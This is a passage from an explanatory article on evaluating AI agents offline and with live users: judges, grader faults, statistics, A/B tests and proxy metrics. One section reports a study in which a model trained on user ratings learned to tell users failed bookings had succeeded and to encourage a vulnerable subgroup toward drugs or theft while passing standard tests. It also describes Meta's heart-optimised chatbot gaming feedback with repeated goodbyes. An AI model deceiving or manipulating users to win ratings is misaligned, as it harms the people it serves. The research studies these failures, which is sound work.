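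hamel.dev is relaxed about using the same model as both agent and judge, provided that the judge has a narrow pass/fail question and matches human labels. That seems right for the shop's question about clear refusals. It is riskier when a company is choosing between two suppliers' models and one of them is also the judge. Favouritism of this kind does more damage than random mistakes, which mostly shrink the apparent gap between two versions. If the new version writes longer replies and the judge likes long replies, the new version gains every time, and adding more tasks won't help.

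Sometimes the judge doesn't have the evidence it needs. OpenAI's guide to testing voice agents describes a false pass in which the transcript looks clean, but the audio was cut off and the model guessed the missing words. The guide recommends having someone check 1–5% of sessions from end to end.

### Letting software choose the tests

Some tools go further and look for the failures themselves. *Do Automated Evals Work?*, a study hosted by the consultancy Parlance Labs, compares automated results with people's labels on 100 traces, according to hamel.dev's reading list. Husain, who co-wrote the hamel.dev guide, linked to the study in September 2026 as an example of automated approaches that had failed to find certain issues. A hundred traces can be enough to show that a tool misses a whole kind of problem, but too few to measure precisely how often it catches a given failure. If a failure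 occurs in 10% of the traces, the tool has only ten chances to catch it, and if it catches eight, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

Husain was commenting on a new Anthropic tool that builds tests inside Claude Code. He and a colleague, Isaac Flath, tried it on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. It found problems with formatting and with handing callers over to a person, and Husain called this the strongest performance yet from a tool that searches for issues in one go. But it also prompted them to pick a test before they had read any conversations, and then combined four checks in one grader, although code could have handled three of them. Husain decided not to use it yet. The tool's author promised changes, so these complaints may soon be out of date.

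### When the test is wrong

Evaluators have to read traces to know whether their graders work. A well-known example comes from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to reproduce published research results from the original code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers then examined the failures and found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After the company fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%.

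The model was the same throughout. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 53 points came from the repairs and how many from the harness. The split matters because a grading fault makes the score misstate what the agent did, while a restrictive harness stops the agent from doing the work.

Anthropic also mentions a grading fault that penalised models for following instructions. The instructions for some tasks in METR's benchmark of long tasks set a target score, but the grader only passed scores above it. Models that stopped at the target, including Claude, failed, while models that ignored it did better.

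Companies have much more reason to investigate a low score for their own model than a high one. If staff read only the failed attempts, they will fix the faults in the evaluation that lower the score but miss those that raise it. They should also read some of the passes, particularly those where the agent did surprisingly little work.

### Old abilities, new abilities and saturation

Once the tasks and graders are reliable, the shop can separate its regression tests from a capability suite, which contains tasks the agent still struggles with. When the agent becomes good at one kind of task, such as refunding part of an order, Anthropic suggests moving those tasks into the regression suite. Descript, whose agent edits videos, runs separate regression and capability suites.

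A capability suite becomes less useful as agents improve. It is saturated when the agent passes every task that can be passed. Suppose that 15 of the shop's 500 tasks are broken, so the best possible score is 97%. An agent that scores 95% fails 25 tasks, but only 10 of those failures are its own mistakes. A new version that fixes half of those mistakes is a big improvement, but its score rises by only one point.

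Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects, rose from around 30–40% to more than 80% in about a year. Private tests can also be too easy or too short. The code-review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests had the model give a single answer, which didn't show its gains on longer work. Qodo then built new tests in which the model worked as an agent.

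hamel.dev suggests making a saturated test harder if possible, and otherwise running it less often or retiring it. The cost of running it matters too. A code check that the agent always passes costs almost nothing, so staff may as well run it on every change. An expensive judge that never finds anything might run every two weeks, unless it is looking for something very harmful, such as a legal assistant that reveals confidential information.

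### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Because an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, its reliability depends on how many attempts the user gets. Two measures describe this. For a task on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance of at least one success in k attempts

pass^k = pᵏ, the chance that all k attempts succeed

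With p = 0.75 and three attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while pass^3 is the 42% worked out earlier. Pass@3 suits a programmer who can run a coding agent three times and keep the best result, and pass^3 suits the shop, because each customer gets one attempt and expects it to work.

These figures apply to one task, and a suite's average can hide a great deal. Here are two agents that both score 75%:

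| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% | 6% |
| Always succeeds on 75% of tasks, never on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The first agent is erratic, and might improve if it checked its own work. The second is completely predictable, so the shop could send the quarter of requests it can't handle to a person. To tell them apart, staff have to run each task several times and calculate pass^k for each task before averaging.

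If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, pass^3 is better estimated by counting the sets of three attempts that contain only successes. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only successes, which gives 47%. Cubing the success rate (0.8³) gives 51%, which is too high because this method can count the same success more than once.

### The margin around one score

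Now suppose that the shop has 500 tasks, runs each once, and the agent passes 400. Its score is 80%, but another 500 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different number. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies for this reason:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n] = √[0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500] ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, about 3.5 points, so the agent's true success rate is plausibly between about 76.5% and 83.5%. The shop would need four times as many tasks to halve the margin.

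A suite of 30 tasks has a margin of about 14 points at the same score. This matters less for a new product, because early changes often have large effects, and a jump from 40% to 80% is clear even with 30 tasks. It becomes a problem later, when most remaining improvements are small.

The formula assumes that the tasks are like a random sample of the requests the shop cares about, that they are independent of one another, and that the graders are right. A suite built from past failures violates the first assumption, so its score doesn't estimate how often customers succeed, however narrow the margin of error. Even a precise score on typical requests may not predict whether people are better off.

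The second assumption often fails too. If the 500 tasks are 100 situations, each phrased in five ways, an agent that misunderstands one phrasing will probably misunderstand the other four. With a moderate correlation of 0.5 between results within a situation, the score's variance triples, and the margin grows from 3.5 points to about 6.

The formula is also unreliable for scores near 100%. If an agent passes all 50 regression tasks, the calculated standard error is zero, as if the agent could never fail. When n attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For 50 tasks that is 6%, or about one customer in 17.

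### Comparing two versions task by task

The shop usually wants to know whether a change has made the agent worse. Suppose the new version scores 77%, 3 points lower than the old one. A drop of around 3% also matters in the Claude Code case described later.

If staff keep only the two totals, or if each version was tested on different tasks, they must treat the scores as independent. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. A drop of 3 points could therefore easily be due to chance, which becomes an unlikely explanation only when the scores differ by about 5 points.

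But both versions attempted the same 500 tasks, and staff can compare the results one by one:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 372 | 28 |
| Old version fails | 13 | 87 |

The result changed on 41 tasks, about 8% of the total. On the other 459, both versions did equally well or equally badly, so those tasks can't favour either. What matters is that 28 tasks got worse and only 13 got better:

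standard error = √[(share worse + share better − difference²) ÷ n] = √[(0.056 + 0.026 − 0.03²) ÷ 500] ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points

The drop is now 3 points with a margin of about 2.5, so the plausible range is from 0.5 to 5.5 points. If a coin toss decided each of the 41 tasks, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 13, in either direction, would come up only about 3% of the time. The shop learned this from the same test runs by keeping the result of each task.

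The shop will sometimes miss a detectable drop. If a change really lowers the score by 3 points and alters about 8% of results, a paired comparison on 500 tasks will detect the drop about two times in three. The shop would need about 700 tasks to detect it four times in five. Without pairing, it would detect the drop only about one time in five with 500 tasks per version, and would need roughly 2,900 per version to detect it four times in five.

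Some of the 41 changes may have nothing to do with the new version. If the old agent always passes 370 of the tasks, always fails 70, and passes the other 60 half the time, its average is 80%. If staff ran it twice, about 30 tasks would change result, and the two scores would typically differ by about 1.1 points. Running every task five times would cut that difference to about 0.5 points. Repetition would make the shop more certain of the agent's score on these 500 tasks, but not of how well it handles the requests that the tasks represent.

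Frequent testing produces false alarms. If staff compare 20 harmless changes with the old version, and each comparison has a 5% risk of a misleading result, there is a 64% chance that at least one change will appear to matter. Staff can guard against this by rerunning the comparison on fresh tasks before acting on a surprising result.

### How GitHub tested a filter for leaked passwords

GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, published in August 2026, shows how a large company handles some of these problems. GitHub hosts programmers' code and scans it for passwords and keys left there by accident. Many of the strings it flags are harmless, so GitHub built a language-model filter to remove these false alarms.

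The team first decided which mistakes it could tolerate. It mainly wanted to raise precision, the share of alerts that flag real secrets. But a version could not advance if it let recall, the share of real secrets that still produce an alert, fall too far, however many false alarms it removed. The filter also had to be fast and cheap enough to use.

In an invented example of this trade-off, the scanner raises 1,000 alerts, 200 of them real. A filter removes 95% of the 800 false alarms, leaving 40, but also hides 4 real secrets, which then go unnoticed. Precision rises from 20% to 83%, and recall is 98%. Only the 200 real secrets can show whether the filter meets the safety limit. With 4 of them missed, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, and adding thousands more harmless strings to the test wouldn't narrow that range.

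GitHub had plenty of old alerts to test on, but the labels were unreliable. A developer may close an alert because it was false, because the password has already been changed, or to get on with other work, and the records can look much the same. GitHub recommends reviewing important or ambiguous cases by hand. It also kept the surrounding code in the test, which exposed a fault that a clean list of passwords would have missed. The model gave a plausible explanation of a neighbouring string instead of the right one, because the neighbouring string had a more suspicious name.

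After each run, the team read samples of the errors and sorted them by cause, since a misleading prompt and a wrong label need different fixes. It changed one major thing at a time and recorded the versions of the prompt, model and dataset. It recommends using LLM judges mainly to sort cases. Clear, low-risk cases can go through automatically, while people review the doubtful or serious ones and a sample of those where the judge was confident.

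The final filter removed 95% of false alarms on the offline dataset and stayed within the recall limit. GitHub doesn't give the size of the dataset or the limit, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. It also describes repeated rounds of testing and repair without mentioning any examples held back for a final test, so the 95% may be somewhat too high. GitHub judged the result good enough to start an experiment with real users.

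## How quality is measured on live users

Suppose the shop's refund agent has passed its offline tests and now handles 2,000 conversations a day. The shop can judge the agent's work from system logs, graded samples, customers' ratings and customers' behaviour. It can collect all of these continuously at fairly low cost, but they are much better for detecting problems than for determining whether a new version is better than the old one. To compare the two versions, the shop needs to randomly assign customers to one or the other and measure the results, which usually takes weeks.

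### Errors, delays and costs

The agent's software logs every failed tool call, how long each reply took and how much text the model processed, which determines the bill. The company can use these logs to find problems without anyone judging the replies. For example, if calls to the payment system start failing an hour after an update, the update probably broke something.

Some faults in a model's writing also show up in these logs. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took the model behind its chatbots with invented personalities on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. The model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. The team used reply length to find the prompts that caused this, changed the training, and cut the rate of such loops in live traffic by 58%.

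But an agent can quickly and cheaply refund the toaster instead of the kettle, without triggering an error message. Unusual numbers can also be harmless, since a customer with a complicated problem may need a long, expensive conversation even if the agent handles it perfectly.

### Grading a sample of conversations

A person or an LLM judge has to read the conversation to catch the wrong refund. The shop can have an LLM judge grade a sample of conversations every day and use the share that fail to estimate the failure rate for all customers, provided it has checked the judge's grades against human labels.

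The judge still doesn't have the correct answer to check against, so a wrong guess about which item a customer meant can look the same as a right one. Sometimes the shop learns the answer later, when the customer complains or an employee reverses the refund, and can then regrade the conversation. But it learns nothing about customers who never got back in touch.

Random samples tend to miss rare faults, so hamel.dev suggests also searching for signs of trouble, such as repeated retries, unusually long conversations or a particular sequence of tool calls. It advises keeping some random conversations in every batch, because a search finds only the kinds of failure someone thought to look for.

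The shop must weight the results of a targeted search before using them to estimate a failure rate. Suppose the judge flags 700 of a week's 14,000 conversations. Staff read 100 of those and find 40 real failures, which suggests 280 among all 700. They read 200 of the 13,300 unflagged conversations and find 4 failures, which suggests another 266. The estimated failure rate is 546 ÷ 14,000, or about 4%. Dividing the 44 failures by the 300 conversations read would give 15%. The weighted estimate is still rough, because nearly half of it comes from the four failures found in unflagged conversations.

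### Thumbs, hearts and complaints

A user who gives a thumbs-down knows what they wanted, while a judge grading the response can only infer it. Anthropic notes that user feedback also reveals unanticipated problems and comes with real examples. But few users give feedback, those who do tend to report severe problems, and they rarely explain what went wrong.

User feedback can be very sparse. Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly, so a chatbot that was excellent at tax questions might get hardly any.

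The people who click differ from those who don't, so more data won't fix this. Suppose 80% of the shop's 60,000 monthly conversations leave the customer satisfied. If 1% of satisfied customers click thumbs-up and 5% of dissatisfied customers click thumbs-down, the shop gets 480 thumbs up and 600 down, an approval rate of 44%. If a designer then moves the thumbs-down button into a menu and only 2% of dissatisfied customers click it, approval rises to 67% even though the agent hasn't changed.

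Users also can't report failures they don't know about. A customer who reads "your refund is on its way" may click thumbs-up and discover only the next week that the agent never sent the money.

### What people do next

Behaviour is much more plentiful than ratings, since every customer does something after reading a reply. The difficulty is working out what it means.

| What the software records | Usual interpretation | Another explanation |
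|---|---|---|
| The user asks again in different words | The answer missed the point | The answer prompted a better question |
| A programmer accepts suggested code | The code was useful | The programmer deleted it ten minutes later |
| A writer edits a draft | The draft was poor | The draft was good enough to polish |
| The conversation continues | The user is interested | The user still has no answer |
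| The user leaves | The problem is solved | The user gave up |
| The user returns the next day | The user liked the product | The refund still hasn't arrived |

The same result can be a good sign for one product and a bad sign for another. Meta wants people to keep talking to its characters, so Nie and colleagues treat a reply within ten minutes as a sign of success. The shop generally wants its customers to get their money and end the conversation.

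Meta found such signals hard to use even with millions of users. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five of them: continuing the conversation, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They used only continuation and the thumbs-up to help choose training examples, because these performed most consistently. They describe user signals as noisy even after extensive filtering.

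A company can get a more trustworthy signal by measuring something closer to the result it cares about. The maker of a coding assistant could check whether accepted code is still in the project a week later. The shop could count customers who contact it again about the same order within 14 days. Both measures take longer to collect than clicks, and neither shows on its own that a new version caused an improvement. Fewer customers might contact the shop again in February just because the Christmas rush is over.

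### Gradual rollout

A company can release a new version to 1% of customers, then 5%, then 25%, while watching for errors, refusals and complaints. A setting called a feature flag lets staff switch everyone back to the old version at once. In *AI Evals vs. A/B Testing*, an article for the experimentation company GrowthBook, Feigenbaum recommends this gradual release after a silent run on live traffic and before a full experiment.

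A rollout limits the damage from a bad version, but the absence of faults early on is only weak evidence that the version is good. At the 1% stage, the shop's new agent handles 20 conversations a day. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 200 would have about a 10% chance of appearing on the first day and a 50% chance within a week.

If the shop gives the new version first to volunteers or to customers in one country, they may differ from its other customers in patience, language or what they buy. Choosing customers at random takes no extra work and makes each stage of the rollout a small A/B test.

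### Why random assignment works

In a full A/B test, the shop randomly assigns each customer one version, which they keep throughout. With enough customers, the two groups will have nearly the same mix of patient, furious and confused people, and will also be similar in ways the shop has never measured. Both groups also experience the same sales and courier strike.

Meta typically gives the new model to 10% of users and the current one to another 10%, and compares them over seven days. It measures breadth, which is the average share of days on which a person used the chatbots, and depth, which is the total use among people who used them at all.

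Average depth, the number of messages per user, can fall when a better model attracts occasional users. Suppose 400 people in the old group send 20 messages each. In the new group, which has the better model, 400 similar people send 21 each, and the model also attracts 100 occasional users who send 5 each. Average depth falls from 20 to 17.8, although nobody is using the product less. A company that looked only at depth would reject the better model, which is a good reason to report both measures, as Meta does.

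An A/B test measures the effect of a whole change, not of its individual parts. Feigenbaum points out that a more capable model is often slower, so if it loses, customers may have disliked either the answers or the wait. The company can slow the old model down to match, though this will annoy some customers. Doing so is sensible if the company expects to make the new model faster soon. Otherwise, the comparison should include the difference in speed, because customers will experience it when they use the new model.

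### How many customers a test needs

If each customer has one conversation, the number needed for each version is roughly:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the current success rate and d is the smallest change the company wants to detect. If 70% of the shop's customers complete their request and the shop wants to detect a change of one percentage point, it needs 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.01², or 33,600 conversations per version. At 2,000 conversations a day, split between the two versions, the test takes 34 days.

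The 16 comes from the standard error of the difference between two groups of n customers, which is √[2p(1 − p) ÷ n]. Under the usual 5% rule, a result counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A real change has to be about 2.8 standard errors to pass that threshold four times in five. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 15.7 × p(1 − p) ÷ d², and people round the 15.7 up to 16.

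| Change to detect | Conversations per version | Time at 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,344 | 2 days |
| 2 points | 8,400 | 9 days |
| 1 point | 33,600 | 34 days |
| 0.5 points | 134,400 | 135 days |

Detecting a change half as large takes a test four times as long. Few companies can wait four and a half months to detect a half-point change, and by then the supplier will probably have replaced the model. The shop needed far fewer tasks offline because both versions attempted the same ones. It can't do that with live users, since no customer has the same conversation twice.

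Measuring a change in a rare outcome takes a very large test. To detect a 10% relative rise in hearts, from 0.1% of messages to 0.11%, Meta would need about 1.6 million messages per version.

The shop should also fix the length of the test in advance. If staff check the result at ten evenly spaced moments and stop as soon as it looks significant, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%.

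### When the same customers come back

The formula assumes that conversations are independent, but one customer's conversations tend to turn out alike, as do five phrasings of the same offline task. A customer who writes clear messages will probably succeed every time, and one who never has the order number ready will keep struggling.

The number of conversations needed grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

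where m is the number of conversations per customer and ρ (rho) is the correlation between one customer's results. With four conversations each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The shop would then need about 63,800 conversations per version, and the test would take 64 days. It would need still more if a few customers wrote much more often than the rest.

This correction could make a published result statistically insignificant. Han and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more hearts, one moderately and one aggressively, and compared them with a version without that training. They assigned users at random but calculated the margin of error as if each of the million messages per version were independent. The aggressive version got 28% more hearts, which would remain significant unless the correction factor exceeded about 9. The moderate version got 9.7% more,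 which would become insignificant with a factor of just 1.17. Ten messages per user, with a correlation of 0.02 between messages from the same user, would produce a factor that large.

Companies can avoid the problem by calculating one result for each customer and then averaging across customers, as Meta does with its breadth measure.

### Novelty, interference and delayed harm

People try new things because they are new. If the shop's agent is given a voice, customers may use it twice as much in the first week and lose interest by the fourth. A change can also make regular users do worse for a while by disrupting their habits. A seven-day test can't distinguish a lasting effect from a temporary one. To tell them apart, the shop can plot the difference between the groups week by week, or look separately at new customers, who never used the old version.

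Another difficulty is that large companies run many experiments at once. Assigning users by a separate coin toss for each experiment keeps each comparison fair, but the results can still mislead if the changes affect each other. Suppose the shop's completion rate is 70%. Friendlier instructions alone would raise it to 72%, and so would a newer model alone, but together they produce such long replies that the rate falls to 67%. If the shop tests both changes at the same time, each with half of its customers, the friendlier instructions raise the rate by 2 points among customers with the old model and lower it by 5 among those with the new one. On average, they appear to lower it by 1.5 points. The newer model appears to do the same, so the shop rejects both changes, although either one alone would have helped. To find this out, the shop has to compare all four combinations, each with only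 a quarter of the customers.

Customers in one group can also affect those in the other. If the new agent passes difficult cases to human staff more often, the queue gets longer for both groups, so the test understates the harm.

Some harms appear only after an experiment has ended. Suppose a travel assistant tells a customer that it has booked a flight for next month when the booking failed. A week-long experiment would count that customer as satisfied, because the customer would not yet have discovered the mistake. To detect such harms, a company can keep a small random group of users on the old version for several months after releasing the new one, and continue to record complaints and cancellations from both groups.

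### Picking the winner exaggerates the gain

Companies often test several candidates and keep the one with the best score. That score is usually too high, because the winner tends to be lucky as well as good. If three candidates are all identical to the old version and luck typically moves each score by one point, the highest-scoring candidate will appear to beat the old version by 0.85 points on average.

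*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash. AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed up to three new sets of instructions. Clinical reviewers checked these, and the company tested them on users for about 48 hours. It excluded any set that did worse on offline tests of safety or flattery. Of the rest, it kept the one that brought the most users back the next day, if it beat the current instructions. The company did this eight times.

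The winners' measured gains add up to a 29.4% increase in next-day return. To correct for the luck involved in winning, Zhu and colleagues pulled each gain towards the average for all the candidates, which reduced the total to 13.2%. Only two of the eight rounds were convincing individually, but the margin of error around the corrected total excludes zero from the fifth round on.

Seven of the eight rounds produced a winner, but this is weak evidence that the changes helped. If three candidates are identical to the current version, at least one will beat it by luck three times in four, so eight rounds of changes that did nothing would produce about six winners on average.

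The share of all Ash users who came back the next day rose by 13.7% over the same period. Zhu and colleagues do not call this confirmation, because the app was also changing in other ways. A cleaner check would keep a random group of users on the original instructions through all eight rounds and compare them with everyone else at the end. This would avoid the need for a chain of corrected estimates and give any novelty effect from the early rounds time to fade.

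### How often expected improvements fail

Web companies ran experiments like these long before chatbots. Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas they tested improved the intended measure. Kohavi later put the figure at 10% to 20% for Google and Bing, where engineers had already made most of the easy improvements.

Meta did better with its chatbots. Seven of the eight models it released between August 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement. The exception, version 12, left breadth of engagement almost unchanged and cut depth by 2.9%. But these eight were finished models that had already passed offline tests, and Meta also runs A/B tests on promising changes to its training, so the success rate for individual ideas was presumably lower.

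The more of a company's ideas fail, the less it should trust a positive result. Suppose it tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really help, and its tests detect 80 of those. About 22 of the 900 useless ideas will also appear to help by luck, so roughly one in five positive results is false. If a third of the ideas had been good, the figure would be about one in seventeen. A company that expects most of its ideas to fail should repeat an important test before building on the result.

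### When the number improves and the product doesn't

The shop counts completed conversations because it can't directly measure whether customers are better off. Once a company chooses versions by a proxy metric like this, or trains on it, the metric can rise without customers benefiting.

Meta's experiment with hearts is good evidence of this because it involved real users and random assignment. The aggressive version got 28% more hearts but scored 16% lower for helpfulness on offline tests, as judged by a model trained on expert annotators' preferences. Its messages were more cheerful, with more exclamation marks and more goodbyes, because people often give hearts to farewells. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%, sometimes turn after turn in reply to somebody typing gibberish. The moderate version got 9.7% more hearts and scored only 4% lower for helpfulness,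 and Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes from it.

Meta chose hearts because they were correlated with retention. Among its users, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This correlation may not be causal, since cheerful people may both give more hearts and come back more. The experiment's 28% increase, on a base of 0.1%, was less than 0.03 percentage points. If the same relationship held, that would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

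Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the tool the model used to book tickets failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, some users of a therapy chatbot wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the model learned to provide it.

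Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of the therapy users respond this way. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data, or using LLM judges to remove bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

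Other language models played these users, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour, so the results can't show how often real users would reward it. They do show that a model can find and exploit a small group without anyone intending it. An ordinary A/B test would be poor at detecting this. If a new version helps 98% of customers by one point and sets back the other 2% by 20 points, the average still rises by about 0.6 points. In the shop's 34-day test, that 2% is 672 people per version, too few to reliably detect a drop of less than about 7 points even if the shop knew who they were.

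Even if a company never trains on user feedback, repeatedly choosing the most popular version pushes its model in the same direction, only more slowly. The flattering GPT-4o update, for example, looked good in its A/B test.

Slingshot's choice of next-day return for Ash is a harder case. Zhu and colleagues argue that the software records it automatically, while many users abandon questionnaires about their symptoms. They also cite evidence that people who used Ash more improved more on a standard depression questionnaire, and point out that the company can't study long-term benefits unless people stay. These are decent reasons, but people who are getting better may find it easier to keep up a routine, in which case bringing more people back wouldn't make them healthier. A chatbot can also bring people back by making them dependent on it, and somebody who has recovered may have no reason to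 return. Slingshot's offline check for flattery should catch some of this. Giving the depression questionnaire to a random sample of users on each version would be more convincing, even if many didn't finish it.

### Harvey and the conversations its staff can't read

Much of this assumes that someone is allowed to read what users wrote. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, handles confidential contracts and court documents. At a panel reported in NanoBits' *Vibes don't scale. Evals do*, its head of applied research, Niko Grupen, said the company "can't look at" customers' prompts, their documents or the model's responses.

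Harvey's own statement is slightly less absolute. Its engineers and operations staff have no access to customer data "except where required or requested by our customers", according to Scott (2026), in *Your Data, Your Control*, who gives a support request as an example. Developers work in a separate environment that contains no customer data, as Harvey's *Security by Design* explains. Customers can also have their data deleted after as little as three hours, so by the time a lawyer spots a mistake, there may be no conversation left to examine. (Anthropic also limits when its engineers can read users' conversations.)

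Harvey's *Scaling AI Evaluation Through Expertise* (2025) says the company monitors anonymised data from its live product to follow trends in performance. Grupen said that staff sort queries into categories and use information about the documents, such as their type, to recreate problems offline. They also run three-week A/B tests to measure how much people use the product.

So the privacy rules leave mostly evidence about users' behaviour, which is the hardest kind to interpret. Harvey might learn that lawyers have stopped using a feature for reviewing contracts without learning that it misreads one type of clause. Even bug reports can be hard to get, one of the company's engineering leads said in the talk *Building Reliable Agents*.

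A/B tests are awkward here too. If Harvey assigns individual lawyers at random, two colleagues on the same case may get different answers to the same question. If it assigns whole firms, it has few units to randomize, since it had just under 400 customers at the time of the talk. Colleagues' results will also be correlated. With 100 lawyers per firm and a correlation of only 0.02, the test would need three times as many lawyers as it would if their results were independent.

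Harvey therefore relies heavily on its own lawyers, who write test questions and compare answers without knowing which model produced them. Before Harvey adopted OpenAI's GPT-4.1, experts rated its answers 5.63 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.10 for the previous model's. Grupen would rather have ten excellent examples of a firm's work than a thousand mediocre ones. That preference is reasonable for finding faults, but ten examples can't show how often the faults occur.

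hamel.dev treats invented data as a last resort in this situation, and lists law among the fields where it tends to miss important subtleties. It recommends first asking whether some customers will share a few real conversations. Failing that, a company can build checking into the product, for instance by showing a lawyer the source of each claim and letting them correct it. The correction records what was wrong, and the person who makes it already has permission to read the document. The customer still has to agree to let the company keep it.

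## Whether offline scores predict results in production

The shop can run its 500 test tasks in an afternoon, but it needs 34 days of live traffic to detect a one-point change in completed requests. If the offline score reliably predicted the live result, the shop could settle most questions in an afternoon. Some companies update their models too often to wait a month for each live result. Cursor, which makes a coding tool of the same name, trains its model on users' reactions and can produce a new version every five hours, though it acknowledges that an update may turn out worse.

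A test has predictive validity if its scores predict a separately measured result. For example, a driving test has predictive validity if people who pass with high marks go on to have fewer accidents. Few companies that describe their offline tests have published enough to show that the tests predict what happens with users.

### What would show that a test predicts

One successful release proves very little. If a version scores higher offline and then does better with customers, a test with no connection to customers would have got that right half the time. The shop needs several versions that it has measured both ways:

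| Version | Offline score | Live completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 66% |
| 2 | 70% | 68% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 4 | 84% | 71% |
| 5 | 88% | 72% |

The offline test ranks all five versions correctly. A random ranking would be correct only once in 120 tries with five versions, but once in six with three. The size of the changes also matters. A straight line through the five results rises by about 0.2 live points for each offline point, so a new model that scores 5 points higher offline should help about one more customer in a hundred, which may not justify a much bigger bill for the shop.

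The agreement could still be misleading. Customers learn how to phrase their requests and staff fix other parts of the website, so the completion rate might rise from one release to the next regardless of changes to the agent. If the offline score rises too, both measures will rank the releases in the same order even if the test measures nothing useful. The shop can avoid this by comparing each offline gain with the gain in an A/B test.

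The shop also has no live results for versions that failed offline, because it never released them. Customers might have been happy with some of those versions. To find out, the shop could occasionally give a low-scoring but harmless version to a small random group of customers.

The most demanding check is to forecast the live result of a version that customers haven't used yet. Staff who keep adjusting a test until it matches the results of five past releases will eventually get a good match, so they should write down a prediction before releasing the sixth. If version 6 scores 92% offline, the line fitted to the earlier versions predicts a completion rate of about 73%. A live result of 69% would suggest the earlier agreement was partly luck or no longer holds.

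### Why a strong correlation can fail for close candidates

People usually summarise the agreement between two sets of scores with a correlation, r. It is 1 when the plotted scores lie exactly on a rising line and about 0 when knowing one score doesn't help to guess the other. A test can have a very high r across a wide range of models and still be nearly useless for choosing between two similar ones.

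Suppose that each offline point is worth one live point on average, and that live results typically land 5 points above or below the prediction. Then:

r = s ÷ √(s² + e²)

Here s is the spread (standard deviation) of the predicted results and e is the typical prediction error, 5 points. Across a dozen models that range from terrible to excellent, s might be 15, which makes r 0.95. Among the candidates for the next release, s might be 2, and r falls to 0.37 even though the test is as accurate as before.

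Under the same assumptions, a model that scores 15 points higher than another offline will also do better in production about 98% of the time. If it scores only 2 points higher, it will do better about 61% of the time.

The test's prediction errors may run in the same direction for two versions of the same agent, perhaps because customers find both abrupt. Those shared errors cancel out when the versions are compared, so the test would then do better than 61%. The shop can find out only by comparing offline and production results for pairs of close versions, not from a correlation across a public leaderboard.

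JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, has a model called Mellum that suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. *Worth Accepting*, an account by the person who led the first Mellum's evaluations, explains that JetBrains used offline tests to reject bad versions and A/B tests to choose among the good ones. The A/B tests each took weeks and measured how often programmers accepted a suggestion and how many characters of it they kept. An offline test that detects only large differences can reject bad versions, even if it can't separate two good ones. But the test has to resemble the product. When JetBrains staff ran the model inside the real editors, they found a mistake in how the software sent requests to the model, which every earlier test had missed.

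### Replit and Zapier

Replit's agent builds apps for people who describe what they want and may never read the code, a practice known as vibe coding. The company created ViBench, a public benchmark that scores these apps on whether they work. Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026) introduces a talk by Replit's head of AI, Michele Catasta. It presents ViBench and a loop of offline and online evaluation as Replit's way of closing the gap between test results and performance in production.

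That amounts to a claim of predictive validity, but the introduction gives no scores, list of versions or live results to support it. Anthropic hosted the talk and sells models to companies that build such agents, so it benefits when those companies feel confident about adopting new models. The benchmark's aim is still sensible. Testing whether an app works comes much closer to measuring what the user cares about than checking whether its code matches a stored answer, although a working app may still not be the one the user had in mind.

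Zapier's customers can build agents that automate business chores. Wilinski and Balocco (2025) report in *Turning Fails into Features* that models the team considered stronger did worse on Zapier's own tests. Many of these tests started from a recorded point in an agent's run and checked only the next step, such as whether the agent chose a particular tool and gave it the right details. The team had built the tests from runs of its existing model, so the expected answers reflected that model's habits, and a new model that reached the same goal in a different way could fail.

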